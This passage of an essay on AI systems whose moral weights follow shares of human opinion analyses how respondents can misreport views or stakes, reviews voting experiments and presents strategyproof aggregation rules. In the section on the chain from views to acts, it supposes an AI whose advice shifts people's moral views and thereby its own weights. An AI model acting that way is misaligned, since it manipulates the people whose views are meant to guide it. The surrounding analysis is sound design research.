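# Feedback and strategic misreporting when an AI's moral weights follow the distribution of human views

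## What does it mean for an AI's moral weights to follow human opinion?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or good, rather than about the facts. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of a person who may not know what to wear because it might rain, or what to have for dinner because eating meat might be wrong. A weather forecast helps with the first question, but people who agree on every fact about pigs and farming can still disagree about whether a pig's suffering counts.

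Neither philosophers nor the public agree on a moral theory, which poses a problem for the designers of an AI system that makes morally significant decisions. One response is to build the system on several theories and give each a share of influence over its decisions. That share is the theory's moral weight, and the weights sum to 1. Distribution-tracking weights match the share of people who hold each theory, so a theory held by 40% of the population gets a weight of 0.4. These weights seem fair, but people can try to move them by misstating what they believe, and an AI that persuades people changes the opinions that set its own weights. The main alternative is belief-grounded weights, which express credences. A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a theory is true, regardless of how many people hold it.

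### How weights turn into a decision

The best-known rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend it at book length. Each theory gives every available act a score, its choiceworthiness. The decision-maker averages the scores, using the weights, and picks the act with the highest average. For an act *a* and theories 1 to *n*, with weights *w* and scores *V*:

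V(a) = w₁V₁(a) + w₂V₂(a) + … + wₙVₙ(a)

In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner named Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence in the view that only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. Newberry and Ord give no scores, so the ones below are illustrative and fit their description.

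| | Human welfare (0.4) | Vertebrate welfare (0.3) | Animal welfare (0.1) | No pork (0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 3 | −20 | −20 | −50 | −16.8 |
| Linguine with clams | 2 | 2 | −20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Lentil curry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The curry wins, as Newberry and Ord also expect, although the view with the largest weight ranks it last. If seven percentage points moved from animal welfare to human welfare and every score stayed the same, the linguine would beat the curry by 0.94 to 0.80. So anyone who cares which dish Kira orders has a reason to care about her weights.

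The sum makes sense only if the scores share a scale, and there is no accepted way to compare the wrong of breaking an absolute rule with a loss of welfare. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes a four-step solution from Kyle Bogosian, who proposed in 2017 that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. The first step merges theories that already share a scale. The second applies to theories that only rank acts, and gives each act a score equal to the number of acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The third divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that no theory gains influence merely by using large numbers. The fourth takes the weighted sum.

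The moral parliament avoids the need for a common scale. Bostrom (2009) published an early sketch of it in *Moral uncertainty*. He had observed that one cannot simply feed moral uncertainty into expected utility theory, because many moral theories conflict with the principle that one should always maximise expected utility. In Newberry and Ord's version, each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its weight, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour a rule under which the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Kira's parliament would have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Sixty of them would firmly oppose the pie and ten the linguine, but none would object strongly to the curry, so the delegates would probably settle on it.

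### Two readings of one number

Both procedures take the weights as given, so they run the same way whether a weight of 0.4 means that 40% of people hold a theory or that the theory is 40% likely to be true. The two meanings belong to different ways of dealing with disagreement, which Robinson (2023) distinguishes with three brief stories in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*.

Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. There is a fact of the matter, and an AI that must advise them can treat their opinions as evidence about it, perhaps giving a probability of 0.5 that the cinema is open. Robinson calls this an epistemic solution. If the AI already knows that the cinema is closed, it has no reason to give Alice's mistaken belief any weight. Carla and Dan, by contrast, want to go on holiday together, but she wants to ski and he wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken,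 and the AI needs a compromise solution, which takes their disagreement as the input to a fair or acceptable settlement. Emma and Fred disagree about whether they have a duty to give their holiday money to charity. On Robinson's assumption that there are moral facts, one of them is wrong, as in the cinema case. Yet they also have to live with a joint decision, as in the holiday case, and it is not obvious which treatment their dispute calls for. (Robinson also describes moral solutions, which apply some theory or principle and largely ignore who disagrees with whom. She finds these the weakest, because they either pick a contested theory or depend on an agreement that may not exist.)

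The readings differ in what would change the number. If 0.4 is a share of the population, it rises when supporters of the theory have more children or when more of them answer the survey. If it is a credence, these events matter only to the extent that they bear on whether the theory is true, and a good new argument can change it before anyone else has heard the argument.

Being unsure which theory is true does not settle which reading to use. In Robinson's example, an AI might be quite uncertain whether a rule making seatbelts compulsory is morally right, yet certain that a fair vote is the right way to handle a dispute about it. She concludes that designers should choose between the two approaches according to which carries less risk of going morally wrong in the case at hand, and that this test favours neither in general.

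### Proposals that pass from one reading to the other

The technical literature often uses a single symbol for both readings. Bogosian clearly starts from the epistemic one. In a passage that Robinson quotes, he asks designers to "assume that there is a correct moral theory which we are searching for". Yet Takeshita and colleagues report that one of his suggestions for setting the credences was to use the proportion of philosophers who endorse each theory. They cite a survey of philosophers in which 32% favoured consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), 31% deontology (which judges them by duties and rules) and 37% virtue ethics (which looks to character). Because the shares were so close, they gave the three theories equal weight in their own system. Such proportions can serve as credences if philosophers' opinions are good evidence about morality, but that is a further assumption,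 and it doesn't justify counting the public's opinions in the same way.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) define a theory's credence as the degree of belief that the agent or its designer has in it. They let the designer set credences from personal belief or "by taking a survey of relevant stakeholders", and later describe a credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours the theory. Their algorithms work the same way under each description, which may be why Ecoffet and Lehman do not choose between them.

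*Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) keeps the formula for expected choiceworthiness but explicitly redefines a theory's credence as the share of the population that adheres to it. The shares were estimated from a survey of 99 Dutch car commuters, who each accepted or rejected 16 proposed transport policies without having to name a moral theory. A policy could raise or lower car tax by 300 euros a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. The researchers then used a latent class model, a statistical method that identifies groups with similar patterns of choice, to estimate each group's size and priorities.

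The model with three groups put 14% of commuters in a class that cared only about lower tax, 65% in a class that wanted improvement on every count and above all fewer injuries, and 22% in a class that cared mostly about travel time. These rounded shares became the weights. The three classes score a policy that reduces injuries and deaths but raises tax and travel time at −2.43, 3.56 and −0.40, for a weighted total of about 1.9. They score the opposite policy, with lower tax, shorter journeys and more casualties, at 1.39, −0.52 and 2.88, for a total of about 0.5. An AI with these weights therefore chooses the safer policy. With the same scores, it would choose the other one if the largest class shrank from 65% to below about 46% and the other two grew in proportion.

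Martinho and colleagues tested whether such an AI would decide differently from one that treats the whole population as a single average commuter. The two disagreed on 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies (1.7%), so the division into classes rarely mattered in this small sample. The number of classes was partly a judgment call. Fit was better by the usual measure with four or more, but they stopped at three because more would be hard to interpret.

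Robinson lists this work among the epistemic solutions, presumably because it uses the mathematics of moral uncertainty, but its weights are hard to interpret as credences. Hardly anyone would take the finding that 14% of commuters care only about car tax to mean there is a 14% probability that car tax is the only thing that matters morally in road policy.

The shift between readings is clearest in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which moves within two paragraphs from allocating seats by number of adherents to allocating them by the probability assigned to each theory. Hendrycks recommends an automated moral parliament as one way to stop an AI from pursuing a single value to an extreme. He begins with real parliaments, where people elect representatives in proportion to how many of them hold each ideology. He then says an AI's parliament would work analogously,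 with delegates for each theory "depending on how likely we think it is to be true". In his example, people think there is roughly a 40% chance that utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise total well-being) is correct, a 30% chance for Kantianism (an ethics of duty) and a 30% chance for virtue ethics.

His wording also allows an intermediate reading. If "people think" there is a 40% chance, the figure might be an average of many people's confidence. The average is the same whether everyone is 40% confident in utilitarianism or 40% of people are certain of it and the rest reject it outright. An AI that used this average as its weight would still be following opinion, since each additional person's confidence would still affect it.

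*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) treats credences as a proxy for the proportion of people who support each theory, though a footnote adds that they may also express one individual's confidence. The paper argues that an AI should adjust these proportions to its circumstances. In its example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either one patient or a stock of scarce insulin. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict consequences well, so it should give utilitarianism less weight even if most people prefer that theory. This adjustment reflects how reliable a theory's verdicts are, which the proportion of supporters alone does not measure.

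### Why follow opinion at all?

Many people who want an AI to follow human opinion do so because they think moral disagreement calls for a fair procedure. Most people who hold this position are not making a mistake about probability.

Their central argument is about domination. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Robinson quotes, observes that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and asks whether there is a fair way to decide which principles an AI should follow, without some people imposing their values on the rest. If each person's view has equal influence on the weights, a company or government cannot install its own doctrine and call it moral truth. Hendrycks has a related worry that a powerful group could permanently fix its values in an advanced AI. He points out that an AI built in the 1960s would have absorbed the racism and sexism of the period, and that present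 norms probably have equally deep flaws. Weights that follow opinion would have started with the same prejudices, but they could have changed as people did.

A more practical argument for following human opinion is that people need to accept the machine's decisions. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who asked over a million people how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, argued that even a unanimous verdict from ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe the attraction as pragmatic because designers with no agreed moral truth to build on can let the machine reflect what people collectively want and leave moral philosophy unsolved.

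Baum and Slavkovik think the last hope fails, because someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule combines them. These are moral choices, and they can be hidden inside a trained model. Robinson doubts that acceptance favours compromise solutions. No compromise rule can guarantee that everyone will accept the outcome, and an epistemic rule that gave everyone's judgment equal influence might be just as acceptable. The argument from domination seems to survive both replies. It requires only that people have a claim to an equal say in decisions that bind them, not that the majority is right or that the procedure is morally neutral.

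### From views to acts, and back

A system with distribution-tracking weights depends on a chain with six links:

1. the moral views that people truly hold;
2. the views that they report, in surveys, votes or choices between examples;
3. the count, which turns the reports into shares;
4. the weights, which the AI sets equal to those shares;
5. the acts that the AI chooses with those weights;
6. the effect of those acts on what people believe, which leads back to the first link.

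Technical proposals tend to concentrate on turning what people report into what the AI pursues. Szabo and Modgil describe a common pipeline that elicits people's ethical preferences in simulated scenarios, derives a numerical objective for each person and aggregates the results. But the fairness argument is about the views people actually hold, so it applies to the weights only if people report those views accurately.

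Strategic misreporting enters at the second link, when people misstate a view, its strength or its stakes to move the outcome towards what they want. A commuter who learns that the survey will set road policy has a motive to give more extreme answers, and a campaign group has a motive to submit answers from people who do not exist. This problem barely arises when the weights are one person's own credences. Newberry and Ord note that most voting systems reward voters who misrepresent their preferences, but that the delegates in a parliament inside one mind are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they vote honestly. A designer who surveys real people cannot stipulate that they will answer honestly.

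Persuasion enters at the last link, because an AI's acts include what it tells people. A system that advises millions of users may shift the moral views that the next survey records. Suppose the road-policy AI also answers commuters' questions about road safety, and its answers gradually lead some of them to care less about injuries. The next estimate of the classes will reflect the change, and the weights will shift with it, even though every commuter answered the survey honestly. The counting rule treats a commuter persuaded by a sound argument the same as one persuaded by a misleading statistic.

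## When does a person or group gain by misreporting a moral view?

Whether a person gains by misreporting depends on what the designers ask and how they turn the answers into weights. They might ask people to divide weight between theories, to name the one theory they hold, or to say how much is at stake under that theory.

### Dividing weight between theories

Suppose an AI uses only two theories, A and B. Five people each report the weight they want A to have, and B gets the rest. Under the mean rule, A's weight is the average of the reports. Each person prefers a weight closer to the one they want.

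| | Weight wanted (honest report) | Only Jon exaggerates | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hugo | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ines | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Jon | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Lena | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A's weight | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Honest reports give A a weight of 0.44, which is too low for Jon. He raises it to 0.50 by reporting 1. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes the same strategy in city budgeting, where a voter who wants a 60/40 split between two projects may report 100/0 if the first has little support.

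Jon's best report follows from simple arithmetic. With *n* people, it is

best report = *n* × (weight wanted) − (sum of everyone else's reports),

cut off at 0 and 1. For Jon this is 5 × 0.7 − 1.5 = 2, so he goes as high as he can. An honest report is best only by coincidence, or for someone who wants A to have a weight of exactly 0 or 1.

The other four can do the same calculation. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that the mean rule has exactly one equilibrium outcome, meaning one final weight at which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. At that equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the final weight reports 1, and everyone who wants less reports 0.

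To find the equilibrium, start with the person who wants the most A and work down. If only Lena reports 1 and the rest report 0, the weight is 0.2. Jon wants more than that, so he also reports 1 and the weight rises to 0.4. Hugo and Ines want only 0.3, so they stay at 0 and the process stops. (If Hugo wanted 0.45, he would report 0.25 and get exactly 0.45. Only a person whose wish coincides with the outcome has a reason to report anything between the extremes.)

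Jon and Lena end up worse off than if everyone were honest, because A's weight is 0.40 instead of 0.44. But neither can improve the result by returning to an honest report. If both were honest while the other three exaggerated, A's weight would fall to 0.30. If only Jon and Lena exaggerated, it would rise to 0.54. The same five opinions can therefore produce a weight anywhere from 0.30 to 0.54, depending on who is willing to misreport. This counts against the argument that distribution-tracking weights give everyone an equal say, since honest people have less say than those who exaggerate.

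Exaggeration does not always distort the result. Renault and Trannoy give an example with four people who want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two report 1 and the other two report 0, so the outcome is 0.5, the same as the honest average. If everyone wants their own theory to have all the weight, nobody has a reason to exaggerate, because their honest reports are already extreme. Only people who want a compromise, perhaps because they are unsure which theory is right, have room to exaggerate. At the equilibrium, the AI cannot tell from their reports who leans slightly towards A and who is certain of it.

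In a very large population, the equilibrium weight *w* satisfies a short equation:

*w* = the share of people who want A to have more than *w*.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, used this equation to measure how far strategic reporting can move the average. If the honest average is *m*, the equilibrium lies between 1 − √(1 − *m*) and √*m*. For an honest average of 0.5, the range is about 0.29 to 0.71, so strategic reporting can shift the weight by up to 0.21. The weight reaches the upper limit when 71% of people want a weight of about 0.71 and the other 29% want 0. The larger group can raise the average by exaggerating, but the smaller group cannot offset this because it can't report less than 0.

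In a less extreme example from the same paper, 40% of people want a weight of 0.4 and the other 60% want weights spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.28. At the equilibrium, the 40% report 1 and everyone else reports 0, so the average is the 0.4 that the 40% wanted.

France's training tax works like the mean rule. Firms must pay the tax but may choose which schools or programmes receive it, so the overall split is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by what each firm pays. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution, although they could divide it. This fits the prediction of extreme reports, though a small firm may simply find one recipient less trouble than several.

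### Naming a single theory

Designers could instead ask each person which theory they hold, and have the AI follow the theory with the most weight. Suppose 40% hold A, 35% hold B and 25% hold C, and C's holders prefer B's verdict to A's. If everyone is honest, the AI follows A. If all of C's holders report B, then B wins by 60 to 40. Just over a fifth of them would be enough, because B needs only a little over five percentage points to overtake A.

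This is ordinary tactical voting, and the result may even be welcome, because 60% of people prefer B's verdict to A's. But the AI may keep using the same weights after that decision. If all of C's holders report B, the AI records no support for a theory that a quarter of the population holds. On a later question, C's holders might prefer A's verdict to B's, and their reports would then count towards the verdict they like less. Tactical reporting is therefore riskier when the weights persist than in a single vote, at least for people who care about many of the AI's decisions and cannot foresee them all.

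The incentive to misreport disappears if the AI picks a theory by lottery, with each theory's chance equal to its share of the reports. Suppose people who hold theory C value its verdict at 10, B's at 6 and A's at 0. If they report honestly, their expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 = 4.6. If they all report B, it is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Each report adds the same small amount of probability to the theory it names, so people do best by naming their favourite, whatever others do. The drawback is that the AI would follow the least popular theory a quarter of the time.

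### Stating what is at stake

Expected choiceworthiness depends on scores as well as weights, and designers may have to ask a theory's supporters how much better one act is than another. Suppose theory A has a weight of 0.8 and its supporters say that act X is better than act Y by 10. Theory B has a weight of 0.2 and its supporters say that Y is better by 10. The AI chooses X, by 8 (0.8 × 10) to 2 (0.2 × 10). If B's supporters claim 50 instead, Y wins by 10 (0.2 × 50) to 8, even though the AI's weights are accurate in both cases.

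A group with weight *s* can outweigh everyone else by claiming more than (1 − *s*)/*s* times the stake that the others claim. B's supporters would have to claim more than 40. A group with a weight of 0.01 would have to claim more than 990, which is no harder to report.

A's supporters can retaliate by claiming 13, which gives them 10.4, and B's supporters can then raise their claim again. This can continue indefinitely unless claims are capped. If the cap is 100, both sides claim 100 and X wins by 80 to 20. The AI is then only counting supporters, and a minority that really has far more at stake can no longer show it.

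Bogosian's proposal to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation would help when there are only two acts, because claims of 10 and 50 come out the same after rescaling. With three or more acts, supporters can still gain by misstating how the acts compare. If B's supporters honestly score Y at 10, a third act Z at 5 and X at 0, Y leads Z by about 1.2 after rescaling. If they score Z at 0 as well, Y's lead over Z grows to about 2.1, while its lead over X shrinks from about 2.4 to 2.1. This helps B's supporters if Z is the act most likely to beat Y.

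I expect false reports of stakes to be harder to catch than false headcounts. An auditor can check whether a respondent exists, but has no independent record of how bad an act is according to a theory.

### What misreporting requires

A person gains by misreporting her moral view only if she cares more about what the AI does than about describing her view truthfully. Moral conviction could make her either less or more willing to misreport. She may feel that a question about right and wrong deserves an honest answer, or she may believe that billions of animals suffer terribly and that a false survey answer is a small wrong if it helps them.

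Moral theories differ on whether misreporting is wrong. Some forms of consequentialism permit a lie that leads to a better outcome, while a strict ethics of duty forbids it. If people act on their theories, supporters of the more permissive ones will misreport more often, and those theories will get more than their share of weight. The size of this effect is unclear, since people often fail to live by the theories they profess.

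A misreporter also needs some idea of what others will report, but often only a rough one. Under the mean rule, she usually needs to guess only whether the final weight will be above or below the one she wants. Renault and Trannoy showed that, in large populations, the equilibrium approaches the same value whether or not people know each other's preferences. When the AI follows the theory with the most weight, C's holders need to know which two theories are in the lead, which they can learn from an opinion poll. People who inflate their stakes need a rough idea of what the other side will claim, and if there is no limit on claims, they can choose an enormous number.

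Coordination matters most when the AI follows the theory with the most weight. If C's holders shift only three percentage points of support to B, A still wins, and they have lowered C's recorded support without changing the outcome. A party, church or campaign group can solve this problem by telling its members what to report, and a group that can create fake respondents doesn't need members. Under the mean rule, each exaggerated report moves the weight by itself, so people can shift it without coordinating.

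### What people do in experiments

Several experiments have tested how people behave under the mean rule, but none involved moral theories. In the laboratory studies, the experimenters assigned each participant a preferred outcome and paid them more the closer the group came to it. This made misreporting easy to detect, but participants had a financial reason to care about the outcome and no personal attachment to the view they were reporting.

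*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) tested whether people reveal their preferences or manipulate their votes, because theories made conflicting predictions. Renault and Trannoy describe it as the first experiment on the subject. They report that misrepresentation was not strong and that the result fell between the honest and strategic outcomes.

Later experiments found more exaggeration. In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) put 168 students in groups of 21. Each student had a position between 0 and 20 and chose a number in the same range, and the outcome was the average of the chosen numbers. The instructions did not mention voting or parties. Among students who knew that the group's positions were evenly spread, 44.4% of choices were at the extreme that theory predicts and 8.9%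 matched the student's true position. The rest were neither, and some were at the centre or the opposite extreme. Students who did not know how the positions were spread behaved much the same.

Feedback made students much more strategic. In the first five rounds, when students did not learn the result, only about a quarter of choices were fully strategic. The researchers then announced the average after each round and let students keep the same position for five rounds. Among those who did not know the others' positions, strategic choices rose from 30% in the first two of these rounds to 51% in the last two. The rate dropped when these students later received new positions, which suggests that many had learned by trial and error what worked in one position without grasping the general principle. Students near the middle exaggerated least (23%, against 58% of those near the ends), possibly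 because they had less to gain.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had groups of five students divide 100 units among three projects, a harder task that is closer to the position of an AI with several moral theories. Half of the 120 participants used the mean rule, and half used a rule that starts from the median. Excluding a case in which honesty was the best strategy, only 5.7% of reports under the mean rule were honest. When students knew only their own preferred division, honest reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of reports matched the equilibrium strategy exactly.

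With three or more options, exaggeration can also lead to a division that is worse than another for at least one person and better for nobody. Puppe and Rollmann note that there may be several equilibria and that some of them are inefficient in this way, as were about 30% of the results under the mean rule in their experiment. The students often tried to be strategic but didn't do it well. In the most confusing set-up, 28% of reports were the best reply to the previous round's result, but 11% matched the equilibrium strategy.

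The main evidence on the other side comes from the same two researchers. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students to vote on real donations, and 140 took part. Each group of 17 invited students could divide 100 euros between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Of the 74 students who voted under the mean rule, only five said they had misreported. One of them wanted 85 euros for the workshop, expected the result to be 51, and reported 100.

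People may not admit to misreporting, but their votes also suggest there was little of it. Votes were no more extreme under the mean rule than under a median rule, which gives people much less reason to exaggerate. Lack of influence cannot explain this honesty either. On average, about five people per group voted under the mean rule, so one vote could move the result by around 20 euros, and most voters overestimated their influence.

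Together, these studies suggest that people can learn to exaggerate within a few rounds but often don't when the vote happens once, the stakes are low and they are not paid for the result. A single academic survey of moral views probably resembles the donation vote. If an AI developer published new weights every year and the weights affected matters that people cared about, respondents would get the kind of feedback that increased exaggeration in the laboratory, and campaign groups would have a reason to explain the strategy to everyone else.

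### Does one person in millions have any reason to bother?

A single report hardly matters in a large population. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) gives an example in which one of 100 voters changes her report from an even split to an extreme one, moving the average from 75% to 74.5%. Among a million voters, the same change would move the average by 0.00005 percentage points. When the AI follows the theory with the most weight, one report usually changes nothing. Puppe and Rollmann cite an estimate that a single vote had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 1992 US presidential election.

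Far more people vote than such odds would seem to justify, so a tiny influence evidently does not stop them from taking part. But this is only a partial answer, because many may vote from a sense of duty, and a dutiful person might also be more inclined to answer honestly.

A better answer is that exaggerating, unlike voting, takes no extra time. Someone who is already filling in a survey can write 1 as easily as 0.7, so the gain from exaggerating only has to exceed her reluctance to lie. In a population of millions, even a slight reluctance would keep a self-interested person honest, so the objection has some force. It is weaker for someone with moral motives. If she thinks the wrong weights would harm everyone the AI affects, the stakes as she sees them grow with the population while her influence shrinks, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

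The objection also assumes that the designers ask everyone. A respondent's influence depends on how many people answer, not on how many the AI affects. Martinho and colleagues estimated their weights from 99 commuters, so each commuter counted for about 1% of the total. If a developer sets the weights of a widely used AI from a survey of 1,000 people, each respondent has a thousand times the influence they would have in a survey of a million.

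A large population does not protect the overall result either. Renault and Trannoy calculated the possible shift of 0.21 for the limit in which the number of people goes to infinity and each person's influence goes to zero. But their calculation assumes that everyone exaggerates whenever it helps even slightly, and the donation vote gives reason to doubt that.

Organised groups are the more realistic concern. If a campaign persuades 5% of respondents to report 1 instead of 0.6, the average rises by 0.02. Changing Kira's dinner took a shift of seven percentage points, so a shift of 0.02 would leave most decisions unchanged. But an AI that makes millions of decisions will face many close enough for 0.02 to change the outcome, and the campaign needs to persuade its supporters only once.

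## Can a different counting rule remove the gain from misreporting?

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better outcome by reporting falsely. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) separately proved that a voting rule that picks a single winner without using chance cannot be strategyproof unless one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins. Their theorem applies when at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order. So if the AI follows the theory with the most weight, no redesign of the ballot will remove every reason to report falsely.

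People's preferences are less varied when they set weights than when they pick a winner. Someone who wants theory A to have a weight of 0.3 will normally prefer 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.6. If nobody ranks 0.3 first, 0.9 second and 0.4 last, a rule doesn't have to handle that ranking, and the theorem no longer applies. The restriction on preferences has to be fairly strong, though. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem by Zhou about dividing a total among three or more options. If people may have any continuous preferences that favour compromise, the only strategyproof rules that can produce a full range of divisions are again dictatorships. Whether a better rule exists therefore depends on what people want from the weights.

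### Two theories: medians with phantom reports

With two theories, A's weight is a single number. People have single-peaked preferences if each has an ideal weight and likes the result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, with such preferences, every strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and never jumps when a report changes slightly sets the weight at the median of people's reports and a set of "phantom" reports. The designers fix the phantom reports in advance, and there is one more of them than there are people.

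The position of the phantoms makes a large difference. The five people from the earlier example want A to have 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, so there are six phantoms. If all six are at 0.5, the weight is always 0.5, which is strategyproof but useless. If three are at 0 and three at 1, they cancel out and leave the plain median of the real reports, 0.3. If the designers space them evenly, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the eleven numbers in order are

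0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 1

and the sixth, 0.4, becomes A's weight.

Jon wants 0.7. Reporting 1 instead changes nothing, because his report was already above the median. If he reports 0.35, the weight falls to 0.35, which is worse for him. Hugo wants 0.3, and he gains nothing by reporting 0, because his report was already below the median. If he reports 0.5, the weight rises to 0.5. Each of the others can also move the weight only away from what they want.

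The result of 0.40 is the same as under the mean rule once everyone exaggerated. In a large population, evenly spaced phantoms set A's weight at the point where it equals the share of people who want A to have more than that, and exaggeration under the mean rule leads to the same point. Jon and Lena therefore don't get back the 0.44 they would have had under the mean rule if everyone had been honest, but honest people no longer have less say than those who exaggerate.

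Even spacing also protects minorities. Freeman and colleagues consider 100 voters who want all the weight on A and 99 who want it all on B. The plain median gives A all the weight, while the median with evenly spaced phantoms gives A 100/199, or about 0.503. A rule is proportional if, when each person wants all the weight on one theory, every theory's weight equals its share of supporters. Brandt and colleagues proved that, for two theories, even spacing gives the only continuous rule that is both proportional and strategyproof. The proof works for any single-peaked preferences, so designers need to know only each person's ideal weight, not how much they dislike departures from it.

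If people would have been honest anyway, phantoms can move the result away from the average of their views. Suppose half the population wants A to have all the weight and the other half wants an even split. The average is 0.75, but evenly spaced phantoms give A 0.5, which is what the second half wanted. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that A's weight under this rule is never more than 0.25 from the average, and that no strategyproof rule has a smaller worst case. The designers lose nothing by using phantoms if everyone would exaggerate under a mean rule. The case for phantoms is therefore strong where people have learned to exaggerate. It is weaker in a one-off survey, because the donation vote on the campus projects suggests that most people answer honestly in that setting.

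### Three or more theories: moving phantoms

With more theories, taking a separate median for each one usually gives weights that don't sum to 1. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three people want the divisions in the first three rows below. The medians of their reports are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to 1.1. Rescaling the medians would make them sum to 1, but the rule would no longer be strategyproof.

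Freeman and colleagues instead let the phantoms move. All of them start at 0 and rise together, in the same way for every theory. The medians rise with them, and the rule stops when the medians sum to 1. In the version Freeman and colleagues call independent markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as the highest one rises.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person wants | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
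| Second person wants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Third person wants | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The final weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under the mean rule, the third person could raise A's weight from 0.47 to 0.50 by reporting 1 for A and 0 for the rest, but the same false report would not change the weights under independent markets.

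A false report can change where the phantoms stop, so it isn't obvious that moving phantoms are safe. The proof splits the effect of a false report into two steps. First, with the phantoms held in place, each theory's median either stays the same or moves away from the weight the person wants. The medians may then no longer sum to 1, so the phantoms have to move up or down to correct the total. This correction may bring some weights back towards what she wants, but by no more in total than the false report moved them away. The proof assumes that she judges a set of weights by the sum of its differences from her ideal weights across all theories.

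Independent markets are easier to understand as a game. Each person has one credit for each theory and may spend all, part or none of it on that theory. A theory's weight is its share of all the credits spent. Freeman and colleagues proved that the game's only equilibrium outcome matches the weights from independent markets. In the example, the first person spends a credit on B and one on C, the second on A and B, and the third on A alone. The totals are 2, 2 and 1, which give weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. As with two theories, the rule computes the result that strategic people would have reached by themselves. Nobody has a reason to stay away either, because answering honestly never leaves a person worse off than not answering.

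People may be fairly honest even under a rule without these guarantees. In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment, some students used rescaled medians, which are not strategyproof. According to a summary by Caragiannis and colleagues, those students often reported honestly. A simple rule that mostly discourages exaggeration might therefore do nearly as well as moving phantoms, and it would be much easier to explain to the public.

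### What a strategyproof rule gives up

The independent markets rule can produce weights that are not Pareto optimal, which means that other weights would suit at least one person better and nobody worse. Suppose one person wants A, B and C to have 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another wants 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The rule gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, although both want A to have 0.8 and would prefer 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Freeman and colleagues also saw in early simulations that the rule tends to pull weights towards an even split. That would favour fringe theories, and designers could increase the effect by listing more of them.

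Only one moving phantom rule is always Pareto optimal. It moves each phantom all the way from 0 to 1 before the next one starts, which minimises the total distance between the weights and what people want. But in the case of 100 voters against 99, it gives all the weight to the theory the 100 favour. Freeman and colleagues concluded that no moving phantom rule can be both proportional and Pareto optimal, though their proof requires at least as many theories as the square of the number of people, which would be a million theories for a survey of 1,000 people.

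Brandt and colleagues removed this loophole by proving that no rule is strategyproof, proportional and Pareto optimal when there are at least three theories and three people. The core of the proof is an example in which Omar wants A and B to have 0.5 each, Petra wants B to have all the weight, and Quinn wants B and C to have 0.5 each.

- If Omar exaggerated and reported only A, the three requirements would force weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Honesty must serve him at least as well, which is possible only if C's weight after honest reports is at most 1/6.
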